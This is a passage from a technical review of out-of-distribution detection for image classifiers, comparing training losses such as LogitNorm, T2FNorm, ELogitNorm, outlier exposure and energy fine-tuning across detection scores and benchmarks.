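The arrangement of a network's activations might indicate which score suits it if accuracy doesn't. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured how tightly each class's activations cluster, how evenly the class means are spread, and how closely the means align with the last layer's weights. They compared 22 scores on small convolutional networks trained with three different losses.

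The scores tended to rank similarly on networks with similar geometry, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.63 depending on the loss. This link remained after controlling for performance on in-distribution images, and it varied with the training loss but not with the use of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A score based on the direction of the class means did best when the classes formed tight clusters aligned with the weights, and fDBD did better when the alignment was weaker.

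Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the geometry of one architecture, VGG-13, to predict a shortlist of about eight suitable scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. They measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. This shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the best single fixed score.

The comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best of eight scores, and a user wouldn't know which one that is. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was 36% for near-OOD images and 65% for the most distant ones. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones, so for networks of that size, it is still safer to choose a score by testing directly.

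## Training with normalised logits

Label smoothing and MixUp shrink the logits as a side effect of softer targets. Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, is meant to improve OOD detection by removing the length of the logit vector from the training loss. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reported gains with all four scores it tested. Results from later tests on other networks are more mixed, and on one dataset the energy score of a LogitNorm network was worse than guessing.

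### Why cross-entropy keeps lengthening the logits

The length of a logit vector is $\|f\| = \sqrt{\sum_k f_k^2}$. Multiplying every logit by the same number above 1 lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so the predicted class stays the same but its probability rises. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 84%, and doubling them raises it to 98%. If the top class is correct, cross-entropy falls from 0.17 to 0.02.

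Once the network classifies a training image correctly, it can therefore always lower the loss by lengthening the logit vector, even though this doesn't improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the average length kept growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN house numbers, which the network never trained on. In the trained network, the average was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN. Logits this long make most predictions confident, even for unfamiliar images.

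### The LogitNorm loss

LogitNorm divides the logits by their length and by a constant $\tau$ before applying the softmax:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/(\tau\|f\|)}}$$

Here $y$ is the true class. The rescaled logits always have length $1/\tau$, so scaling up $f$ no longer changes the loss. Training can lower the loss only by turning $f$ towards the true class. With ten classes, the ideal unit vector has 0.95 for the true class and −0.105 for each of the others.

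The constant $\tau$ has to be small. With $\tau=1$ and ten classes, even the ideal direction puts the top logit only 1.05 above the rest, so the true class can't get a probability above 24%. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is then at least 0.80. Their bound is below the exact minimum of 1.42 because it allows all the logits to take their extreme values at once, which would make the vector longer than normalisation permits.

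Wei and colleagues used $\tau=0.04$ for CIFAR-10, which rescales the logits to a length of 25. This is about twice the length an ordinary network reaches, so training still favours near-certain predictions on training images. Confidence drops only at test time, when they skip the normalisation and compute scores from the raw logits, which had an average length of 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN.

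The raw probabilities are much too low to use as estimates of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points. Dividing all logits by one temperature, fitted on held-out images, reduced it to 0.41 points, slightly better than the 0.66 points for an ordinary network rescaled the same way.

Choosing $\tau$ takes some computation because each value requires training another network. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.05, using Gaussian noise as stand-in OOD data.

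### Why a penalty on length fails

Adding a penalty, $\lambda\|f\|$, to the cross-entropy loss is a simpler way to shorten the logit vector. Wei and colleagues tried this on the same Wide ResNet. The table gives average logit lengths, with SVHN as the OOD set, and FPR95 for MSP averaged over six OOD sets.

| Loss | Length, ID | Length, OOD | Ratio | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 49.52 |
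| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 57.62 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 15.65 |

The penalty shortens the logits about equally for ID and OOD images. The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its last-layer weights, which shortens every logit vector by the same factor and so doesn't help to tell ID from OOD. Cross-entropy still favours longer logits, so the two terms of the loss conflict, and with a large $\lambda$ training sometimes failed to converge.

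A penalty on the penultimate activations has the same problem. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) found in *T2FNorm* that the penalty left average activation lengths of 3.0 for ID images and 2.8 for OOD images, and lowered FPR95 only from 53.4% to 50.9%.

The reason LogitNorm separates the lengths is less obvious, since its loss doesn't depend on them. Wei and colleagues leave the theory to future work. A plausible explanation is that weight decay shrinks all the weights, while the loss rebuilds those needed to point the logits of training images in the right direction. Unknown objects activate fewer of the features behind those weights, so their activations and logits stay short. Regmi and colleagues give a similar explanation for the short OOD activations in their own method.

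The separation in logit length between ID and OOD images is weaker with more classes. For a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, Regmi and colleagues measured average logit lengths of 1.98 for ID images and 0.80 for SVHN images. When the training data were CIFAR-100, the averages were 1.03 and 0.66.

### The 2022 results by score

Wei and colleagues trained Wide ResNets five times with each loss and applied four scores. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over six far-OOD sets.

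| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.35 |
| ODIN | 40.32 | 12.95 | 70.71 | 58.13 |
| Energy | 26.82 | 19.14 | 70.87 | 65.46 |
| GradNorm | 58.98 | 17.78 | 87.01 | 61.89 |

Every score improves with LogitNorm, but the size of the gain varies a great deal. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm lowers FPR95 by 34 points with MSP and by 8 with energy, which goes from the best of the four scores to the worst. On CIFAR-100, energy starts level with ODIN and again ends with the highest FPR95, although GradNorm has a lower AUROC (81.41% against 84.84% for energy).

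Wei and colleagues emphasise the 34-point gain, but someone who already used energy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would have gained 14 points by retraining with LogitNorm and switching to ODIN. On CIFAR-100, the best pair improves by 13 points.

MSP has one of the two largest gains on CIFAR-10, partly because LogitNorm shortens the logits, which has the same effect as a high temperature. When the logits are small, MSP ranks images roughly by the gap between the top logit and the mean, as ODIN already did at $T=1000$. On CIFAR-100, where the logits are shorter, MSP and ODIN are nearly level, at 58.35% and 58.13%.

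When predictions are confident, GradNorm depends mostly on an image's total activation, because the softmax factor in the score hardly varies. When logits are short, the softmax factor grows roughly in proportion to their length, and total activation also differs more between ID and OOD images. GradNorm multiplies the two factors, so its score differs even more between ID and OOD images.

LogitNorm had little effect on some of the sets included in the averages. On Places365, the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 fell from 81.09% to 80.20% with MSP and rose by about one percentage point with both ODIN and energy.

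### Why energy needs a lower temperature

The energy results in the table depend on changing the temperature. Liu and colleagues recommend $T=1$ for ordinary networks, but for the networks trained with LogitNorm, Wei and colleagues set $T=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and $T=0.01$ on CIFAR-100, without explaining why.

The reason is the length of the logits. When all $K$ logits are small compared with 1, expanding the exponentials gives

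$$\log\sum_k e^{f_k} \approx \log K + \bar f + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean logit and $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance of the $K$ logits. The first term is the same for every image. If the mean is near zero, the last term is $\|f\|^2/(2K)$. With ten classes, this comes to 0.11 at the average ID length of 1.48 and 0.01 at the average OOD length of 0.49. The threefold difference in length, which is what LogitNorm achieves, therefore changes the energy score by only 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 in the mean logit can cancel it.

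The next table shows this with two invented inputs. The first has a logit vector that has the average ID length and points in the ideal direction. The second has ten equal logits, so the network gives every class the same probability.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1.4, then nine of −0.156 | ten of 0.2 |
| Length | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| MSP | 34.5% | 10% |
| Energy, $T=1$ | 2.46 | 2.50 |
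| Energy, $T=0.1$ | 1.40 | 0.43 |

At $T=1$, energy ranks the unfamiliar input higher because its mean logit is 0.2. Dividing by $T=0.1$ gives the familiar input logits of 14 and −1.56, so the top logit determines the score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the top logit makes up 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images. In the example at $T=1$, it makes up 57% for the familiar input and 8% for the unfamiliar one.

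More classes make the problem worse. On CIFAR-100, Regmi and colleagues measured lengths of 1.03 and 0.66, a difference that changes the energy by less than 0.01 at $T=1$.

Lowering the temperature to $T=0.01$ makes the energy score practically MaxLogit, which still rises and falls with the mean logit. MSP and ODIN don't depend on the mean, which may be why energy still came last in Wei and colleagues' tests. The LogitNorm loss tends to remove a nonzero mean on training images, because such a mean uses up part of the normalised logit vector's fixed length without widening the gaps between logits, but nothing in training controls the mean on OOD images.

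### T2FNorm normalises the activations

T2FNorm, the method of Regmi and colleagues, works one layer earlier. During training it divides the penultimate activations by their length and by $\tau=0.1$:

$$f = W\,\frac{z}{\tau\|z\|} + b$$

Training then applies ordinary cross-entropy to these logits. The last-layer weights can still grow, so the loss doesn't fix the length of the logits, whereas LogitNorm does. The network also normalises when it predicts a class. For OOD scoring, it skips the normalisation but keeps the division by $\tau$, so the last layer receives $z/\tau$.

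Skipping the normalisation at test time is essential. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's average FPR95 was 19.7% without it and 48.7% with it. For MNIST digits alone, the figures were 3.1% and 44.1%. Normalising at test time makes the length the same for every image, which removes the difference that training produced. That difference is proportionally larger than with LogitNorm. The activations had average lengths of 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for SVHN, compared with 1.90 and 0.69 with LogitNorm.

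Regmi and colleagues compared cross-entropy, LogitNorm and T2FNorm on a ResNet-18, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet, with five runs each. They used nine OOD sets, some of them near-OOD. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the networks and OOD sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-10, T2FNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
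| MSP | 51.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 79.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| ODIN | 38.8 | 20.4 | 18.7 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| GradNorm | 66.7 | 28.0 | 20.9 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 61.7 |
| DICE | 40.6 | 32.7 | 23.2 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 60.6 |
| Energy | 34.5 | 55.3 | 20.1 | 75.0 | 68.5 | 63.0 |

LogitNorm's results with MSP, ODIN and GradNorm broadly agree with those from 2022, but its CIFAR-10 result with energy does not. Regmi and colleagues describe energy as parameter-free, which implies $T=1$. At that setting, LogitNorm raised energy's FPR95 by an average of 21 points across three networks. FPR95 rose from 35.4% to 54.9% on the Wide ResNet and from 30.3% to 73.9% on the DenseNet, but fell slightly on the ResNet-18, from 37.7% to 37.0%.

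T2FNorm avoids this largely because it keeps the division by $\tau$. Multiplying the activations by 10 also multiplies the logits by 10, apart from the constants $b_k$. This has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the energy temperature to 0.1. T2FNorm's 35-point lead over LogitNorm with energy is therefore measured at two different effective temperatures. With MSP and ODIN, which depend less on the scale of these logits, T2FNorm leads by about 2 points.

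### DICE on these networks

Regmi and colleagues provide the only test of DICE on networks with normalised logits or activations that seems to exist. They dropped 90% of the weights, as Sun and Li did for CIFAR. This is FPR95 by network:

| Training data | Network | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 27.6 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 36.5 | 32.5 | 26.0 |
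| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 30.8 | 38.0 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 76.4 | 59.1 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 63.4 | 68.2 | 61.2 |

On average, LogitNorm also improves DICE's results on the ResNet-18 and the Wide ResNet, but it worsens them on the DenseNet, the architecture on which DICE had its best early CIFAR results. These averages can mislead because the metrics sometimes disagree. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, LogitNorm improved DICE's FPR95 by 8 points but reduced its AUROC from 81.0% to 73.5%.

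Regmi and colleagues attribute DICE's weaker performance after LogitNorm training to the last-layer weights, which LogitNorm makes small and even. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average positive weight was 0.032 with LogitNorm, compared with 0.107 with cross-entropy and 0.283 with T2FNorm. DICE works best when a few large contributions make up most of each logit. If the contributions are spread evenly, the 10% that DICE keeps carry less of the useful signal.

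The temperature probably matters too, since the last step of DICE is to compute an energy score and LogitNorm logits have small norms. A fair test would be to run DICE with $T=0.1$ on these networks, but nobody appears to have done so.

Even so, DICE does much better than plain energy on the CIFAR-10 LogitNorm networks, by 36 points on the DenseNet. The mask removes most of the negative contributions, so the mean logit should rise with the length of the activations. The mean logit, which was noise before, would then help separate ID from OOD images. This explanation fits the algorithm, but Regmi and colleagues didn't measure the mean logits.

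### Energy at the default temperature in a later test

Abrahao (2026) reran LogitNorm on ResNet-18 networks in *GEODE*, a paper that proposes a different training loss, and defined energy with $T=1$. The table gives near-OOD AUROC after 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and 400 on CIFAR-100.

| Training data | Loss | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 88.03 | 87.58 | 90.64 |
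| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 89.74 | 91.04 | 89.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 81.69 | 82.03 | 81.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 78.59 | 74.49 | 77.76 |

On CIFAR-10, energy is the best of the scores compared here for a LogitNorm network, even at $T=1$. On CIFAR-100, it does 7.5 points worse on a LogitNorm network than on one trained with cross-entropy. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC is 29.67% on a LogitNorm network, compared with 82.50% on an ordinary one, so the LogitNorm network usually gives OOD images a higher score than in-distribution images.

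These swings make sense if the mean logit largely determines the ranking at $T=1$. The mean logit can be higher for ID images on one network and higher for OOD images on another, and with 200 classes the length of the logit vector does almost nothing to correct this. These results don't show that LogitNorm networks hold too little information for energy to work, because Abrahao didn't try a lower temperature.

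### Feature collapse

Ding and colleagues offer another explanation for LogitNorm's uneven results, based on the penultimate activations. They describe two kinds of collapse.

In dimensional collapse, the activations vary along only a few directions. Ding and colleagues computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of the training activations, which measure how much the activations vary in each independent direction. With LogitNorm, several of these values were close to zero. Images that differ only in a collapsed direction become hard to tell apart with any score.

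In origin collapse, OOD activations gather near zero. This already happens with cross-entropy, and Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm encourages it, because the length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the activations. Dividing by one is then much like dividing by the other, and the length of $z$ is its distance from the origin. They support this with a bound:

$$\sigma_{\min}\|z\| - \|b\| \;\le\; \|f\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|z\| + \|b\|$$

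Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $W$. The lower bound can fail when there are more units than classes, as in a ResNet-18 with 512 units and ten classes, because some changes in $z$ then have no effect on $Wz$. An activation vector in one of those directions can be long and still leave the logits equal to the constants. But their measurements on real networks showed the two lengths rising together.

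Origin collapse isn't always harmful, because MaxLogit, GradNorm and T2FNorm use the shortness of OOD activations. It becomes a problem for scores that need more than length, most clearly KNN, which compares only directions. Abrahao's KNN results got worse with LogitNorm on both datasets. Dimensional collapse could explain this, but a change of temperature could not.

"Collapse" can also refer to neural collapse, in which the activations of each class gather tightly around their mean late in training. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing this with an extra loss harms OOD detection, but cites work by Haas and colleagues in which normalising activations brought on neural collapse earlier and improved detection. Abrahao suggests that LogitNorm interferes with neural collapse. For CIFAR-100, extending LogitNorm training from 100 to 400 epochs left MSP's AUROC at 78.6%, while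 the same extension of ordinary training raised it from 80.3% to 81.7%. Compact classes can therefore accompany either better or worse detection, depending on how training produces them.

### ELogitNorm scales by distance to the boundaries

Ding and colleagues designed ELogitNorm to prevent feature collapse. It divides the logits by the average distance from the activations to the decision boundaries:

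$$D(z) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne\hat y}\frac{f_{\hat y}-f_k}{\|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ELogitNorm}} = -\log\frac{e^{f_y/D(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/D(z)}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$. The fDBD score uses the same average.

There is no $\tau$ to tune, because the network's weights set the size of the rescaled logits. If every pair of weight vectors is a distance $L$ apart, the mean gap between the top logit and the others is $L \cdot D(z)$ before the division and always $L$ after it.

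Ding and colleagues argue that this avoids collapse because the scaling factor is zero on a much larger set of points. In their approximation, LogitNorm's factor is zero only at the origin, while $D(z)$ is zero wherever all the classes tie. For a ResNet-18 with 512 units and ten classes, those points form a 503-dimensional set. But when the constants $b_k$ are zero, this set includes the origin, so activations could still collapse to a point, even though they don't have to. The measured singular values are better evidence, since they were much more even with ELogitNorm.

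### ELogitNorm's results by score

Ding and colleagues tested six scores on OpenOOD. The next table covers ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It gives AUROC before and after switching from cross-entropy to ELogitNorm, and FPR95 for the far-OOD sets, presumably by OpenOOD's convention.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 → 92.89 | 90.73 → 96.68 | 31.72 → 13.73 |
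| GEN | 88.20 → 92.42 | 91.35 → 96.73 | 34.73 → 14.00 |
| ReAct | 87.11 → 92.31 | 90.42 → 96.78 | 44.90 → 13.74 |
| SCALE | 82.62 → 92.36 | 86.46 → 96.94 | 67.49 → 13.18 |
| KNN | 90.64 → 92.56 | 92.96 → 96.60 | 24.27 → 15.19 |
| fDBD | 90.61 → 91.87 | 93.19 → 96.92 | 23.84 → 12.63 |

ELogitNorm is the clearest case of a gain that carries over to other scores. All six scores improve on both groups of OOD sets, and their far-OOD FPR95 values end up within 3 points of each other. SCALE improves by 54 points, mostly because it did so badly on the ordinary network. fDBD, the best score on each network, improves by 11 points.

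LogitNorm with MSP does almost as well on CIFAR-10, at 92.33% on near-OOD data and 96.74% on far-OOD data. Abrahao measured only 89.74% on the same near-OOD test with the same architecture, so its results evidently depend on details of the training.

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm differ more with other scores. Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm severely degrades ReAct, and Abrahao measured an AUROC of 26.53% for LogitNorm with ReAct on ImageNet-200. ELogitNorm improves ReAct on CIFAR-10 and on the far-OOD sets of the other two datasets.

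Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to feature collapse, but the size of the logits could also explain it. ReAct's last step is to compute the energy score, so small logits are a problem for ReAct too. ELogitNorm's raw logits appear to be larger than LogitNorm's. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error of the raw outputs was 58.7% for LogitNorm and 26.7% for ELogitNorm. If nearly all of that error is underconfidence, the average confidence was about 36% for LogitNorm and 68% for ELogitNorm. SCALE may avoid the problem because it multiplies each image's activations by at least 2.7 after a ReLU. In Abrahao's tests, LogitNorm raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 82.55% to 90.50%. Running ReAct on a LogitNorm network with $T=0.1$ would help distinguish the two explanations.

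Ding and colleagues report no results for ODIN, plain energy or DICE, the three best-known scores after MSP, so there is no direct evidence on how ELogitNorm affects them.

### Losses on near-OOD images

With more classes, the gains are mostly limited to far-OOD images. For MSP, the AUROCs are:

| Training data | OOD sets | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27 | 78.47 | 79.68 |
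| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76 | 81.53 | 84.51 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34 | 82.66 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13 | 93.04 | 93.58 |
| ImageNet | near | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 |
| ImageNet | far | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

LogitNorm loses 0.7 to 1.8 points on near-OOD images in all three cases. ELogitNorm loses less than a point with MSP in two of them, but more with some other scores. On CIFAR-100, all six near-OOD results fall, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for KNN to 2.7 for ReAct. On ImageNet-200, ReAct falls by 3.3 points and SCALE by 4.0, from 84.84% to 80.84%. The paper's supplement nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent on near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

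The drops in AUROC on CIFAR-100 come mainly from CIFAR-10, one of the two near-OOD sets. With MSP as the score, training with ELogitNorm lowered AUROC from 78.47% to 76.00% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 82.07% to 83.37% on Tiny ImageNet.

For full ImageNet, the near-OOD average combines a drop on SSB-hard with a gain on NINCO. LogitNorm lowered AUROC from 72.09% to 67.50% on SSB-hard and raised it from 79.95% to 81.73% on NINCO, while ELogitNorm reached 70.52% and 83.24%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many SSB-hard images contain ImageNet classes, so the drops there may partly reflect images wrongly labelled as OOD. Another weakness of the ImageNet comparison is that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs with the new losses, while the cross-entropy figures match those of the public model, which apparently had no extra training.

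On ImageNet-200, fDBD's AUROC with ELogitNorm is within 0.25 points of its AUROC with cross-entropy on all five OOD sets, although most other scores change by several points. The two rows may come from the same network by mistake, so I would not count them as evidence that fDBD is unaffected by ELogitNorm.

The next table compares the best of the six scores for each kind of training. All values are AUROC.

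| Training data | Near-OOD, cross-entropy | Near-OOD, ELogitNorm | Far-OOD, cross-entropy | Far-OOD, ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64 (KNN) | 92.89 (MSP) | 93.19 (fDBD) | 96.94 (SCALE) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.31 (GEN) | 80.12 (KNN) | 82.40 (KNN) | 85.40 (fDBD) |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.84 (SCALE) | 83.33 (fDBD) | 94.45 (fDBD) | 96.08 (KNN) |

Retraining improves the best far-OOD result by 2 to 4 points, but it improves the best near-OOD result only on CIFAR-10. The original LogitNorm with MSP looks weaker by this standard. On CIFAR-100, KNN on the ordinary network beats it on both near-OOD images (80.18% against 78.47%) and far-OOD images (82.40% against 81.53%).

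### Does accuracy suffer?

Wei and colleagues conclude that LogitNorm maintains accuracy, whereas Ding and colleagues report a clear degradation. Their figures side by side:

| Source | Training data and network | Epochs | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 200 | 94.75 | 94.69 | – |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 200 | 95.01 | 95.14 | – |
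| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 200 | 94.55 | 94.37 | – |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 | 95.06 | 94.30 | 94.47 |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 200 | 95.10 | 94.83 | 95.11 |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 | 77.25 | 76.34 | 76.67 |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 200 | 77.47 | 76.06 | 77.37 |
| Ding and colleagues | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 90 | 86.37 | 86.04 | 86.39 |
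| Ding and colleagues | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 200 | 86.58 | 86.41 | 87.12 |

For CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues report 75.23% for cross-entropy and 75.12% for LogitNorm. This 0.1-point difference is smaller than the differences of 0.9 and 1.4 points that Ding and colleagues found.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, and the networks and training schedules differ. On CIFAR-10, doubling the epochs cut LogitNorm's loss from 0.8 points to 0.3, close to the differences Wei and colleagues measured after 200 epochs. Longer training didn't help on CIFAR-100.

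Regmi and colleagues, who proposed a competing method called T2FNorm, also found a drop in accuracy that varied with the network. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on a ResNet-18, 0.5 on a Wide ResNet and almost nothing on a DenseNet. T2FNorm lowered it by 0.6 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the DenseNet, but raised it by 0.2 on the Wide ResNet.

ELogitNorm roughly matches the accuracy of cross-entropy after 200 epochs and beats it by half a point on ImageNet-200. After 100 epochs, it is still 0.6 points behind on both CIFAR datasets, so it too can lower accuracy when the training schedule is short.

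## Training with outliers or for one particular score

LogitNorm and its variants train only on ID images, so their losses don't directly control how the network responds to unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning add images from outside the training classes and train the network to give them low scores. VOS and NPOS generate artificial outliers, and CIDER arranges the activations to suit a distance score. Most of these methods target one score, and their papers usually report results for that score alone, so there is little evidence on whether the gains carry over to other scores.

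### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tune a trained classifier on its usual labelled images together with a set of unlabelled outliers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network gives every class the same probability. For images, $\lambda$ is 0.5.

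Because $\log p_k$ is the logit $f_k$ minus the log of the softmax denominator, the second term for a single outlier equals

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x') - \bar f(x')$$

with $T=1$, where $\bar f$ is the mean logit. Equal probabilities give an outlier the lowest possible MSP and a mean gap of 0, so outlier exposure acts directly on MSP and on ODIN at a high temperature. Its effect on energy is less direct because, like cross-entropy, the outlier term doesn't constrain the mean logit. If the mean stays near zero anyway, as it tends to with cross-entropy, an outlier's energy score should fall towards $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

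For the CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, after removing those that appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned the networks for ten epochs. Using 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as using a larger sample. With MSP as the score, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

Outlier exposure also raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 86.9% to 93.7% for a network with an extra output that estimates the network's confidence. The outlier loss in that experiment acted on the extra output instead of the softmax, so the result isn't evidence that a gain with one score carries over to another.

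### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues replace the outlier term with two penalties on the energy score, one for each kind of image. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, s_{\text{in}} - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, S(x') - s_{\text{out}})^2\big]\Big)$$

where $S$ is the energy score and $\lambda$ is 0.1. An ID image incurs a penalty if its score is below $s_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier does if its score is above $s_{\text{out}}$. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were 23 and 5. The CIFAR-10 photograph with an energy score of 11.19 would therefore incur a penalty of 139 before weighting, while the house number with 7.11, if it were a training outlier, would incur only 4.5. For a pair like this, most of the initial pressure is on raising the ID score.

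The next table shows how differently the two losses treat outliers. Both sets of logits are invented, and the penalties leave out $\lambda$.

| Outlier's logits | MSP | Energy score | Outlier exposure penalty | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, then nine of −5 | 99.96% | 5.0 | 9.0 | about 0 |
| ten of 10 | 10% | 12.3 | 2.3, the minimum | 53 |

Energy fine-tuning does not penalize the first outlier, although its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is close to 1. The second outlier has a higher energy score than many ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but outlier exposure does not penalize it.

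The energy penalties can also move the mean logit. The gradient of the energy score with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k$, and these gradients sum to 1 over the classes, while those of cross-entropy and the outlier exposure term sum to 0. Training can therefore raise all the logits of ID images and lower all those of outliers. Energy and MaxLogit benefit from this shift in the mean, but it doesn't affect MSP or ODIN.

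*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) adapts the outlier penalty to collections in which some classes are much more common than others. It gives outliers associated with the common classes a larger margin and more weight.

### The original results

Liu and colleagues compared both kinds of fine-tuning with scores on a Wide ResNet that had not been fine-tuned. The values below are FPR95. iSUN is a set of scene photographs.

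| Training data | OOD set | Energy | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure, MSP | Energy fine-tuning, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 33.68 | 44.18 | 6.32 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 40.14 | 68.57 | 19.07 | 9.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | average of six | 33.01 | 37.08 | 8.53 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 81.04 | 26.10 | 72.39 | 67.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 79.47 | 21.23 | 69.36 | 64.83 |
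| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 85.82 | 57.52 | 65.91 | 28.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | average of six | 73.60 | 54.04 | 58.10 | 47.55 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods reduce errors far more than changing the score in any way on the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary network beats both methods by about 40 points or more on iSUN and resized LSUN, and it has a lower average FPR95 than outlier exposure.

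The last two columns differ in both the training and the score, so the 5-point advantage of energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 may come partly from scoring with energy instead of MSP. Scoring each fine-tuned network with both scores would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned only once for each dataset, with a fixed random seed, though the largest differences are too big for the choice of seed to matter much.

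Accuracy hardly changed in these experiments. The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.16% to 5.32% with outlier exposure and fell to 4.87% with energy fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 it rose by at most about half a percentage point.

### A later comparison finds smaller gains

Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the same methods on a Wide ResNet with the same six OOD sets. They used 300,000 random images as outliers because 80 Million Tiny Images had been withdrawn. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC from both papers.

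| Method | CIFAR-10, Liu | CIFAR-10, Sharifi | CIFAR-100, Liu | CIFAR-100, Sharifi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary network | 51.04 / 90.90 | 51.52 / 90.80 | 80.41 / 75.53 | 80.39 / 75.37 |
| Energy, ordinary network | 33.01 / 91.88 | 33.40 / 91.76 | 73.60 / 79.56 | 74.15 / 79.26 |
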